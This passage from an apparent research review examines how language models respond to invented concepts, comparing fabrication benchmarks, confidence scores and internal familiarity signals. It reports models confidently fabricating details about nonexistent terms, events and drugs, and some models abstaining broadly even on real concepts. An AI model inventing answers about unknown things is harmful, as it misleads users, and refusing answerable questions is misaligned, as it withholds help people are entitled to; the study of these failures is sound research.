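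Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were good at doubting a concept's existence but bad at the other questions. When set to reason briefly, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fabricated on 4% of the existence questions about terms and 73% of the "where" questions. At the medium setting, the "where" rate fell to 44%, but Jung and Gonen calculated this from finished replies only. The model often reasoned until it ran out of space, and it finished only a quarter of its replies to those questions. Had it completed the others, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether more reasoning helps.

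### Specialist fields

Extra training on medical or legal text reduced fabrication about invented terms in one model and increased it in two others. MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, fabricated less on invented medical terms than the general model, 47% against 90%. BioMistral 7B fabricated more than the Mistral model it came from, 76% against 67%, and the legal model SaulLM 7B fabricated more on legal terms than its base model, 90% against 64%. Extra training on a field may teach a model to write fluently about any term that sounds as if it belongs there.

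Some fields also have a better way to check whether a concept exists than searching web text. A new bacterial species gets an officially recognised name only after publication in a particular journal, and public registries list those names. For *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues invented 200 bacteria that are absent from the registries, naming 50 by each of four methods. The first method uses English phrases like "Crimson Horizon", which are the least realistic names. The second combines random Latin words, as in "Corpus magnum". The other two pair a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus") or an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli").

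Münch and colleagues asked 57 models to label their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let the model reply that it had no information. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. The 92% figure overstates the rate of false claims, because one version of the question has no "no information" option, which leaves "limited" as the most honest answer.

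The top models' near-perfect results may also overstate how well they would handle ordinary questions about invented concepts. Choosing a knowledge label is closer to answering "Does it exist?" than "What does it mean?", and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the first question. A model that correctly labels its knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" might still describe the organism to a user who asks what it does.

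### Recognition and willingness to refuse

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest overall fabrication rate of the six main models in PhantomBench. It may be good at recognising which concepts are real, or it may decline many questions of every kind. To find out, Jung and Gonen asked the models the same questions about common real concepts. Most models abstained much more on the invented concepts than on the common ones, so their refusals were selective. But the three that fabricated least, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the other models on the real concepts, so their low fabrication rates come partly from general caution.

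In signal detection terms, an abstention rate reflects a single threshold, which the developer set through training. Two models could distinguish real from invented concepts equally well internally and still have very different fabrication rates if one developer rewarded helpful answers and the other rewarded caution. Gemma 3 12B's fabrication rate may understate its ability to make this distinction. It fabricated on 87% of the "meaning" questions about terms, but answered yes for only 33% of the same terms when asked whether they existed. A low fabrication rate is still useful because users read the replies and not the internal scores, but measuring how well a model can tell known from novel concepts requires a graded confidence score and a set of real concepts for comparison.

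### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

People ask language models about rare diseases and minor court cases, where a fabricated answer could hurt someone and few readers could spot it. They seldom ask about invented concepts like "entermolecule chemistry". Testing models directly on rare concepts takes a lot of work because someone has to establish the facts about each one, so Jung and Gonen checked whether models respond similarly to invented and rare concepts.

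Abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rates for rare concepts and 0.31 with the rates for common ones across 64 settings. Each setting combined one of eight models, one of four kinds of question, and either terms or names. Settings with many abstentions on invented concepts usually had many on rare concepts too.

The correlation doesn't show that models abstain equally often on rare and invented concepts. It would be 1 even if every model abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones. PhantomBench can therefore help to rank models by how they are likely to behave on rare concepts, but its 7% and 73% are not estimates of how often a model fabricates about a rare disease. The correlation also concerns averages over hundreds of concepts, so it doesn't show that a confidence score that flags invented terms would flag the particular rare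 ones a model doesn't know.

The wording of the abstentions gives some further support. Jung and Gonen sorted them into five kinds: admitting uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and accepting the concept as real while declining to give the detail requested. They calculated what share of one group's abstentions would have to change category for its mix of categories to match another group's. The median share across models was 9% between invented and rare concepts, and over 40% between common concepts and either of the other groups.

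Much of that gap comes from the last category. When models abstain on a common concept, they often accept that it exists but reply that it has no particular date or place. That is a reasonable answer to a question about where a branch of chemistry is located, and it has little to do with ignorance. Such replies probably also weaken the correlation between common and invented concepts, because two different behaviours get the same label.

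Another way to avoid artificial names is to use real terms that are too recent for the model to have learned. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built *NewTerm* from words and phrases that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries had added in 2022 and 2023. They had a version of GPT-4 with an earlier training cutoff guess each meaning from the spelling, and favoured terms for which its guesses were far off. One is "tall relative", meaning an influential patron. This made names that explain themselves less common, and because the terms have real definitions, the researchers could test whether models understood them. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when models didn't understand the new term in a question.

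But the questions have fixed choices, so they don't show whether a model would respond that the term is unfamiliar. The terms also stop being novel once developers train on newer text, although Deng and colleagues found that models with later cutoffs still missed some of them. An invented concept stays novel longer, at least until the benchmark ends up in training data. Jung and Gonen plan to release their software so that others can generate new names when that happens.

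### How often current models guess about real facts

The newest model tested in PhantomBench is Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The latest figures on how those leading models behave when they don't know something come from a test of real facts, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

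Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guess rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers. The lowest rate on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

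Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the guessing rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures are from September, before the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy. The apparent rise from 51% to 59% may therefore reflect a change in the questions rather than in the models.

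A model can have a high guess rate and still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That implies it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is a guess rate of roughly 57% on the 21% it didn't get right. A model that answered 40% correctly and had a guess rate of 20% would also be wrong on 12% of all questions, but it would know about half as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. Wrong answers have since become much rarer relative to right ones, at least for the best model.

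A low guess rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than any of these, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a true answer, so these figures can't replace a test with invented concepts. A model can recognise the drug or law in a question and still get the detail wrong, and the guess rate measures whether it declines to answer when it lacks that detail. A model that rarely guesses at dosages might still accept a drug that doesn't exist, particularly if the user asks what the drug treats.

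## Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between samples

A refusal is a coarse signal because a model either declines or answers. Several measures give a finer score based on the model's output, without using its internal activations. This section illustrates each measure with the "Delta Air train crash", the invented accident that Gemma placed in North Tarrytown. The methods come from published studies, but the scores for the crash are hypothetical.

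### A written rating and the probability of "yes"

Getting a written confidence rating from a model takes only a prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) ask a model to answer a question and then rate its confidence as a whole number from l (no confidence) to u (absolute certainty). If the model gives a rating of c, its score is (c − l) / (u − l). For example, if someone asks where the crash happened and the model answers "North Tarrytown" with a rating of 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is 0.85.

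Unlike the rating, token probabilities can show how close the model came to writing a different number, if the model's provider makes them available. A researcher asks whether the model knows of the crash and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before the model writes anything. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses the score P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.42 and "No" 0.28, while the remaining 0.30 goes to other openings, such as "I". The score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. Dividing by the sum keeps the probability of other openings from lowering the score. Phalod uses "True" and "False" instead, and adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each word before dividing.

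The wording of the question determines what the score measures. "Do you know of this crash?" is about familiarity, while "Is North Tarrytown the correct answer?" is about factual reliability.

### The probabilities of the answer's own words

A researcher can also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of asking the extra question. Suppose the model writes "North Tarrytown" as three tokens, "North", "Tarry" and "town", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.98. Their natural logarithms are −1.20, −0.22 and −0.02.

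For an answer of L tokens, the mean log-probability is (1/L) Σ log p(tⱼ), where p(tⱼ) is the probability of token j given the prompt and the tokens before it. Here it is −0.48, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.62 per token. The minimum log-probability, min log p(tⱼ), is −1.20.

The whole answer has a probability of only 0.24, so the mean makes the model look more confident than it was about the place. Once the model has written "North Tarry", the rest of the name is almost certain, and such predictable tokens pull the mean up. The minimum token probability avoids this problem, but in a long explanation the least likely token may just be an unusual adjective.

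In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measure confidence using only the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and log 100 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. First-token confidence is 1 − H / log 100.

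Suppose the first token of the reply about the crash could be "North" (0.30), "Chicago" (0.20), "Atlanta" (0.20), "Sleepy" (0.15) or "Detroit" (0.15). The entropy is 1.57 and log 100 is 4.61, so the confidence is 1 − 1.57/4.61 = 0.66. That seems high for a model with five possible answers because the scale reaches 0 only when 100 tokens are equally likely.

### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

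A researcher measures sample agreement by asking the model the same question several times with sampling turned on. Suppose ten replies about the crash give North Tarrytown, Sleepy Hollow, Chicago, Atlanta and Detroit twice each. Two of the ten match the greedy answer, "North Tarrytown", so agreement is 0.2. Another ten samples would probably give a slightly different score.

But North Tarrytown changed its name to Sleepy Hollow in 1996, so four of the replies name the same place, and agreement by meaning is 0.4. Gabriel and Wang use a separate model to test whether one reply implies another, and they group two replies together if each implies the other. That would probably work for "Chicago" and "the city of Chicago", but a small model may not have learned that the village was renamed.

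Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the groups, giving −Σ s(g) log s(g), where s(g) is the share of replies in group g. The replies about the crash form one group with a share of 0.4 and three with 0.2, which gives 1.33. Treating North Tarrytown and Sleepy Hollow as different answers would give 1.61. With ten replies, the value ranges from 0, when all of them mean the same thing, to log 10, or 2.30, when no two do. High values mean uncertainty, so researchers reverse the sign to get a confidence score. Another version weights each reply by its probability instead of counting replies.

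Grouping works best for short answers. Two paragraphs about a concept rarely mean exactly the same thing, so Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, measure how similar the explanations are. They sample ten explanations, compare every pair, and average each explanation's similarity to the others. The highest average is the score. One version compares words in context and another compares whole texts. Ten invented accounts of the crash might still be similar, since all would probably mention carriages, casualties and an investigation.

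### Concept guessing

Luo and colleagues also proposed their own measure. The model writes a short paragraph explaining a concept, and software replaces the words of the concept's name with dots. The model then has to identify the concept from the masked explanation. If it can recover the name, the explanation and the name are probably linked in its weights.

The model might describe the right concept in different words, such as "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor" for Pepsi. The software therefore searches only for replies that contain the original name. It keeps up to 30 candidate replies at a time and uses the probability score of the best one as the familiarity score.

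An explanation of the Hindenburg disaster would describe an airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937, which is enough to identify the name. An explanation of the Delta Air train crash might describe a collision at a level crossing in North Tarrytown. Many names would fit that description, so the crash might score 0.60, compared with 0.95 for the Hindenburg disaster.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the method on Beyfortus, a drug that protects infants from a respiratory virus and was new at the time. When asked what Beyfortus was for, the open-weight model Vicuna-13B generated the answer that it treats type 2 diabetes. When asked to explain the name, it generated a description of a hypothetical term combining "beyond" and "fortune". Given that explanation with the name masked, it generated "beyondwealth". The real name scored 0.681, below a threshold based on well-known concepts, so the system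 ran a web search and then produced a correct answer.

This measure could wrongly rate an unfamiliar concept as familiar if its name is descriptive. A model could explain the non-existent "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" as an Australian event for brief horror movies, and might then guess much of the name from that explanation. Synonyms could cause the opposite error if a model understands "myocardial infarction" but strongly prefers to write "heart attack". The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so Luo and colleagues couldn't test models available only through a company's interface.

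### A comparison on concepts from 2023

Luo and colleagues tested the measures on 180 concepts from seven fields, including medicine, law and music. They invented 74 of these, basing them on real concepts. The other 106 are real, but a model may not be able to explain them all, so they labelled these concepts separately for each model. GPT-4 rated the model's explanation of each real concept from 1 to 9 by comparing it with a reference explanation. Concepts rated above 5 counted as known.

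Some measures had thresholds that classified every concept as known, so their accuracy equals the share of known concepts. These accuracies imply that 86 of the 180 concepts counted as known for Vicuna-13B and 69 for MPT-7B. So 20 real concepts counted as novel for Vicuna and 37 for MPT.

The table gives the AUROC for known against novel concepts when the prompt named only the concept and its field.

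| Measure | Vicuna-13B | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you familiar with it?" | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Minimum log-probability | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Agreement of ten samples (words) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreement of ten samples (whole texts) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Concept guessing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

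Concept guessing did best on all four models, and sample agreement came second. Scores for the familiarity question varied most, from 0.90 for Vicuna to nearly chance for Falcon and MPT.

The scoring rule may have contributed to this. Luo and colleagues used the reply's probability as the score if the reply contained "yes", and 1 minus that probability otherwise, rather than dividing P(Yes) by P(Yes) + P(No). Suppose one model replies "Yes" with probability 0.42 and another replies "No" with probability 0.42. The first gets 0.42 and the second 0.58, so the model that denied knowing the concept gets the higher familiarity score. Long replies might make this worse, because a full sentence usually has a lower probability than a single word.

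The rule might also explain a reversal in a later version of the study. When Luo, Xiao and Ma (2024) added Llama 2 13B Chat and tested whole questions instead of single concepts, the familiarity question had an AUROC of 0.322.

Perplexity is usually the exponential of minus the mean log-probability. Reversing its sign gives the same ranking as the mean log-probability, so the two measures should have the same AUROC. But Luo and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.651 and 0.784 for Vicuna. They must have calculated the two measures in different ways or over different stretches of text, but they don't explain how.

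The labels probably favour concept guessing too. GPT-4 graded the model's explanation, and concept guessing takes its score from an explanation of the same concept. A vague explanation could lower both the label and the score, while the familiarity question doesn't use an explanation. When crowd workers instead of GPT-4 graded Vicuna's explanations, concept guessing fell from 0.966 to 0.920, while the familiarity question only fell from 0.902 to 0.895. The remaining gap of 0.025 on 180 concepts could easily be due to chance.

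All four models are also from 2023 and much weaker than current ones. The comparison is still useful because it pairs known concepts with novel ones, which most recent comparisons don't do.

### Newer tests on right and wrong answers

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions from two collections, and measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, agreement by meaning 0.793 and stated confidence 0.700. The advantage of first-token confidence over agreement by meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, so they describe the two measures as roughly equal. However, first-token confidence needs only one answer per question, compared with eleven for agreement by meaning.

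Grouping answers by meaning hardly helped, since counting exact matches between them scored 0.791. This is probably because the answers were short, which left little room for rewording. Stated confidence was the weakest measure on average, but for Qwen2.5 7B it was marginally the best on one collection.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, found a different ranking of the measures on a wider range of tasks. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on 17 datasets, eight of them for question answering. On those eight, semantic entropy averaged between 0.59 and 0.66, and stated confidence beat it for three of the four models. Among the measures based on output alone, perplexity did best for the two Llama models, and asking the model whether its own answer was true did best for the two Qwen models. Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, and some of their datasets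 supply a passage that contains the answer. Either could explain part of the difference from Gabriel and Wang's results.

None of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main table is below 0.5, though more than a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.51. With so many values that close to chance, some should have fallen below 0.5. Li and colleagues may have folded them, replacing each value below 0.5 with one minus that value, in which case the weakest measures look better than they are.

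Phalod found that, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, asking a model to check its own answer ranked answers much better than the mean log-probability did for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and for both Qwen models. If at most 10% of Qwen 7B's answers could be wrong, it could answer 46% of the questions using the check, compared with 1% using the mean log-probability.

On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, only Qwen 7B clearly improved, from 0.593 to 0.667. The total log-probability of the answer scored 0.742 there without a second prompt, though on its own set of selected answers. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Size and training for reasoning weren't enough to make the check useful. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to imitate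 a reasoning model ranked its answers worse with the check than without it on both benchmarks.

### Why these results don't settle the question for novel concepts

The newer tests measure factual reliability, and a confidence measure can do well on them without detecting novel concepts. Suppose a model is asked ten times where the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival takes place and answers "Melbourne" every time. Sample agreement is 1, semantic entropy is 0, and the first token's probability is close to 1. All three measures would classify the festival as known.

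Correct abstentions cause a similar problem. If a model replies all ten times that it has no record of the Delta Air train crash, the replies agree perfectly, and the crash is rated as familiar on sample agreement. The stock phrases of a refusal may also have high token probabilities. A researcher can give abstentions a low score by rule, but then much of the detection comes from the rule rather than the confidence measure. Li and colleagues leave abstentions out, which is reasonable for comparing right and wrong answers but removes the replies in which a model correctly answered that it didn't know.

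First-token confidence may also be less informative for explanations than for short factual answers. A model asked for a birthplace has to commit to an answer early, but a model asked to explain a concept might begin by repeating the concept's name, whether or not the concept is real. Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers and warn that their results may not carry over to longer ones. They also don't expect the measure to catch false answers that the model assigns a high probability.

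A few studies test output-based measures on novel concepts more directly. Brzezinka tested semantic entropy on invented athletes, and Mouchon compared stated confidence and yes-or-no confidence with a detector attached to a memory.

### Training a model to report what it knows

Researchers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. Hager and colleagues did this by adding a confidence phrase to each training answer. They sampled 100 answers to each question, counted how often each answer appeared, and used graded questions to convert that frequency into a realistic probability that the answer was correct. They chose the phrase based on this probability.

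After this training, two small models had an AUROC between 0.632 and 0.784 for distinguishing right from wrong answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The untrained models scored between 0.539 and 0.587 when asked for their confidence. The trained models also did better than semantic clustering in all four comparisons, using one answer instead of 20 samples. But they got fewer questions right than the untrained models. Llama 3B's accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 61% to 53%.

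*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains the yes-or-no reply instead. The researchers make many copies of a model, each with slightly different random changes to its weights. They ask each copy trivia questions and, separately, whether it knows the answers. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 point for any answer with a "no". The researchers then shift the original model's weights towards the changes that earned the most points. If they had rewarded only accurate yes-or-no replies, a copy could have scored perfectly by getting every question wrong and always replying "no".

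The trained Qwen2.5 models' AUROC of about 0.75 might only mean that they had learned to say "yes" to familiar-sounding questions. To check this, the researchers first taught the smallest Qwen model facts about fictional events until it answered about half of the questions on them correctly, then ran their method using only real trivia. Afterwards, the model's "yes" and "no" replies about the fictional facts seemed to track its knowledge better. Their d′, a score from signal detection theory that is 0 when "yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers, rose from 0.20 to 0.65. If the underlying confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, that is a rise in AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.68.

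This evidence is weaker than it looks. After training, the model's replies matched its actual performance on 48.97% of the questions. It got 48.91% of the questions wrong, so always replying "no" would have matched almost as often. Together with a positive d′, these figures imply that the model replied "no" nearly every time and that the improvement depends on very few "yes" replies. A graded score such as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) would better test whether the training works for new knowledge.

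### The case for stated confidence

Stated confidence works with any model that can follow an instruction, including commercial ones whose providers don't reveal token probabilities. It also seems to work better in stronger models. Gabriel and Wang's average of 0.700 comes from small models, while Dai and Wang found an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.74 and 0.84 for five others. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the poor results from small models may not apply to large ones.

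A written rating may also reflect information that the answer's token probabilities don't. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, then showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later they repeated the questions with an added option to abstain.

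Stated confidence was worse than the option's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for that probability and question difficulty. The two measures were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed one model's internal activations directly. The model's abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed the activations most strongly away from those of confident answers, and 7.0% when they pushed toward them. This shows that something like confidence affects whether the model abstains. But they chose the confident examples using token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that whatever produces the written rating also affects abstention, and the evidence for stated confidence is still only a correlation.

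A signal that leads a model to abstain also may not reliably indicate what the model knows. When GPT-4o had the option to abstain, it declined 566 of the 1,000 questions, which resulted in 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. The prompt encouraged caution by saying that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

### Few values and sensitivity to wording

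Models use a small share of the ratings on a 100-point scale. In Dai and Wang's tests, the six main models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at exactly 100, but only 79% of those were right. Because these answers all have the same rating, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

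Dai and Wang compared five confidence scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, and found that ratings on the 0–20 scale were the most informative about whether answers were right. The 0–20 scale outperformed the finer 0–100 scale for all seven models in that comparison, though only slightly for GPT-5.2. Models adapt poorly to unusual scale limits. When the lowest possible rating was 60, they still gave most of their ratings near the top of the scale.

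The wording of the prompt matters too. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Instructions that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model paraphrase the instructions 20 times, and 13 of the paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

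Yes-or-no probabilities have the same weakness. When Phalod reworded the self-check as an audit of the answer, Qwen 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. The mean log-probability scored 0.611, so the rewording moved the self-check from below the simpler measure to slightly above it. The wording hardly mattered for the same model on ARC-Challenge.

Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, likewise found that confidence estimates often change with the prompt and may stay the same when the meaning of the answer changes. Xia also traced written confidence to influential training examples and concluded that models may copy general expressions of certainty without learning when the evidence justifies them. This could be a particular problem for invented concepts with realistic names. For example, a model could pick up the factual tone of news reports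 about train crashes and give an invented crash a high confidence rating, despite having no information about it.

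## Signals of familiarity inside the network

The measures so far use what a model writes, or the probabilities of what it might write next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also inspect the intermediate numbers the model computes, which are available before it writes the first word of its answer.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds an adjustment to the numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model converts the list into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The smallest Bielik model has 32 layers, and its list has 1,536 numbers.

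A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is known. Researchers fit the weights using concepts they have labelled as known or novel. With 1,536 weights and only 84 names, a probe could fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so they have to test it on names it wasn't trained on.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without such labels, to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. In symbols, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction (a fixed list of numbers), and each a is that feature's strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it.

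### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track familiarity, and much of the later work builds on their results. They first sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could recall their attributes. For each entity, they then recorded which features were active at the last token of the name.

Each feature then received a separation score. For a feature meant to detect unknown entities, this is the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known ones that do. A feature active on 80% of the unknown entities and 10% of the known ones would score 0.7.

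A feature could score well overall by responding only to obscure basketball players. To avoid this, Ferrando and colleagues found each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also discarded features active on more than 2% of random text. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen "unknown" feature responds to a player called Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" feature responds to LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

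Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested the two features on 800 entities not used to select them. The known feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown feature 0.745. These scores are far from perfect, but each comes from a single feature, whereas a probe can combine thousands of numbers.

### What steering adds

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about familiarity, but the model might never use it. The measure could also be picking up something that only correlates with familiarity, such as an unusual spelling. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's output changes.

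Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it refused to answer even without steering. Adding the unknown feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known feature reduced them slightly. The unknown feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

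Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads retrieve facts about a named entity. When the researchers strengthened the unknown feature, these heads attended less to the name, even for known entities.

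But the steering added a change about twice as large as the activations, which may push the network into states that no real question produces. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions, where steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown feature, only at the name, to a high value that it reaches on real questions. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature there to the much higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

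Che and Li also compared questions that use different names for the same thing, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known feature made no difference.

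Directions based on all the activations had larger effects. Che and Li calculated each direction by subtracting the average activations for unknown entities from those for known entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the values for questions about known entities with those from matched questions about unknown ones. This reproduced 89% of the usual difference in abstention, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the two figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, so removing it in one place has little effect. Familiarity seems to influence abstention, but the two features Ferrando and colleagues found are probably only a small part of the process.

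*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. The model could then fabricate an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact. The same post extends the Gemma work to several languages and finds entity features that three languages share. Steering worked even where Gemma's knowledge was wrong. In Arabic, for example, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

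### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish

Brzezinka tried to detect familiarity without training a probe or an autoencoder. The idea was that recalling a known entity would concentrate activity in relatively few of a layer's neurons, while making something up would spread it over many.

The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Four Bielik models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, were asked in Polish "Who is …? Answer in one sentence.", with "What is …?" for cities. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

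Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i in one layer. Its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ², and two formulas measure how concentrated the activity is:

- inverse participation ratio = Σ pᵢ²
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If all of them have an activation of 1, each has a 0.25 share of the total squared activation, the ratio is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If one has an activation of 3 and the others stay at 1, its share is 0.75 and the others have 0.083 each. The ratio rises to 0.58 and the entropy falls to 0.84. One divided by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, which drops from 4 to 1.7.

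The table gives the AUROC for famous against invented athletes. The first row uses the better of the two formulas for each model.

| Measure | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of activity | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
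| Number of tokens in the name | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Across all four groups of names, concentration scored between 0.95 and 1.00 and the probe between 0.99 and 1.00. Brzezinka picked the best layer for each value. Picking this way could produce a score of 0.70 to 0.74 by luck alone, but the results are well above that. The concentration formulas also need only one pass through the prompt, while semantic entropy needed five answers and a second model to group them.

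### Other explanations for the signal

Famous and invented names differ in more than familiarity. The invented athletes' names were slightly longer, so length alone partly separated them from the famous ones (last row of the table). Invented names may also contain unusual combinations of letters.

Comparing famous names with obscure real ones avoids the problem that made-up names can look odd. For athletes, concentration still scored between 0.97 and 1.00 in this comparison. This is the study's best evidence that the signal reflects familiarity and not just the oddness of made-up strings.

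Concentration scored between 0.70 and 0.82 at distinguishing obscure athletes from invented ones. A signal that reflected only familiarity should barely separate the two groups, since the models know almost nothing about either. Brzezinka treats these values as an upper bound on the effect of odd or implausible names. Some of the separation could also come from slight familiarity with the obscure athletes. In either case, the signal is a poor way to tell a real but obscure person from one who doesn't exist.

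The wording of the question mattered more for probes. Probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on another, with AUROCs of 0.985 or higher, but some probes trained on cities did badly on people. On the 7B model, one that Brzezinka trained on cities scored 0.637 on athletes. The questions about cities began differently, so Brzezinka asked about cities and writers again using the same wording, "What do you know about …?". Probes trained on writers then scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82 or slightly higher on writers for the two larger models, so the difference in wording doesn't fully explain their poor results on people.

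### A test with less famous names

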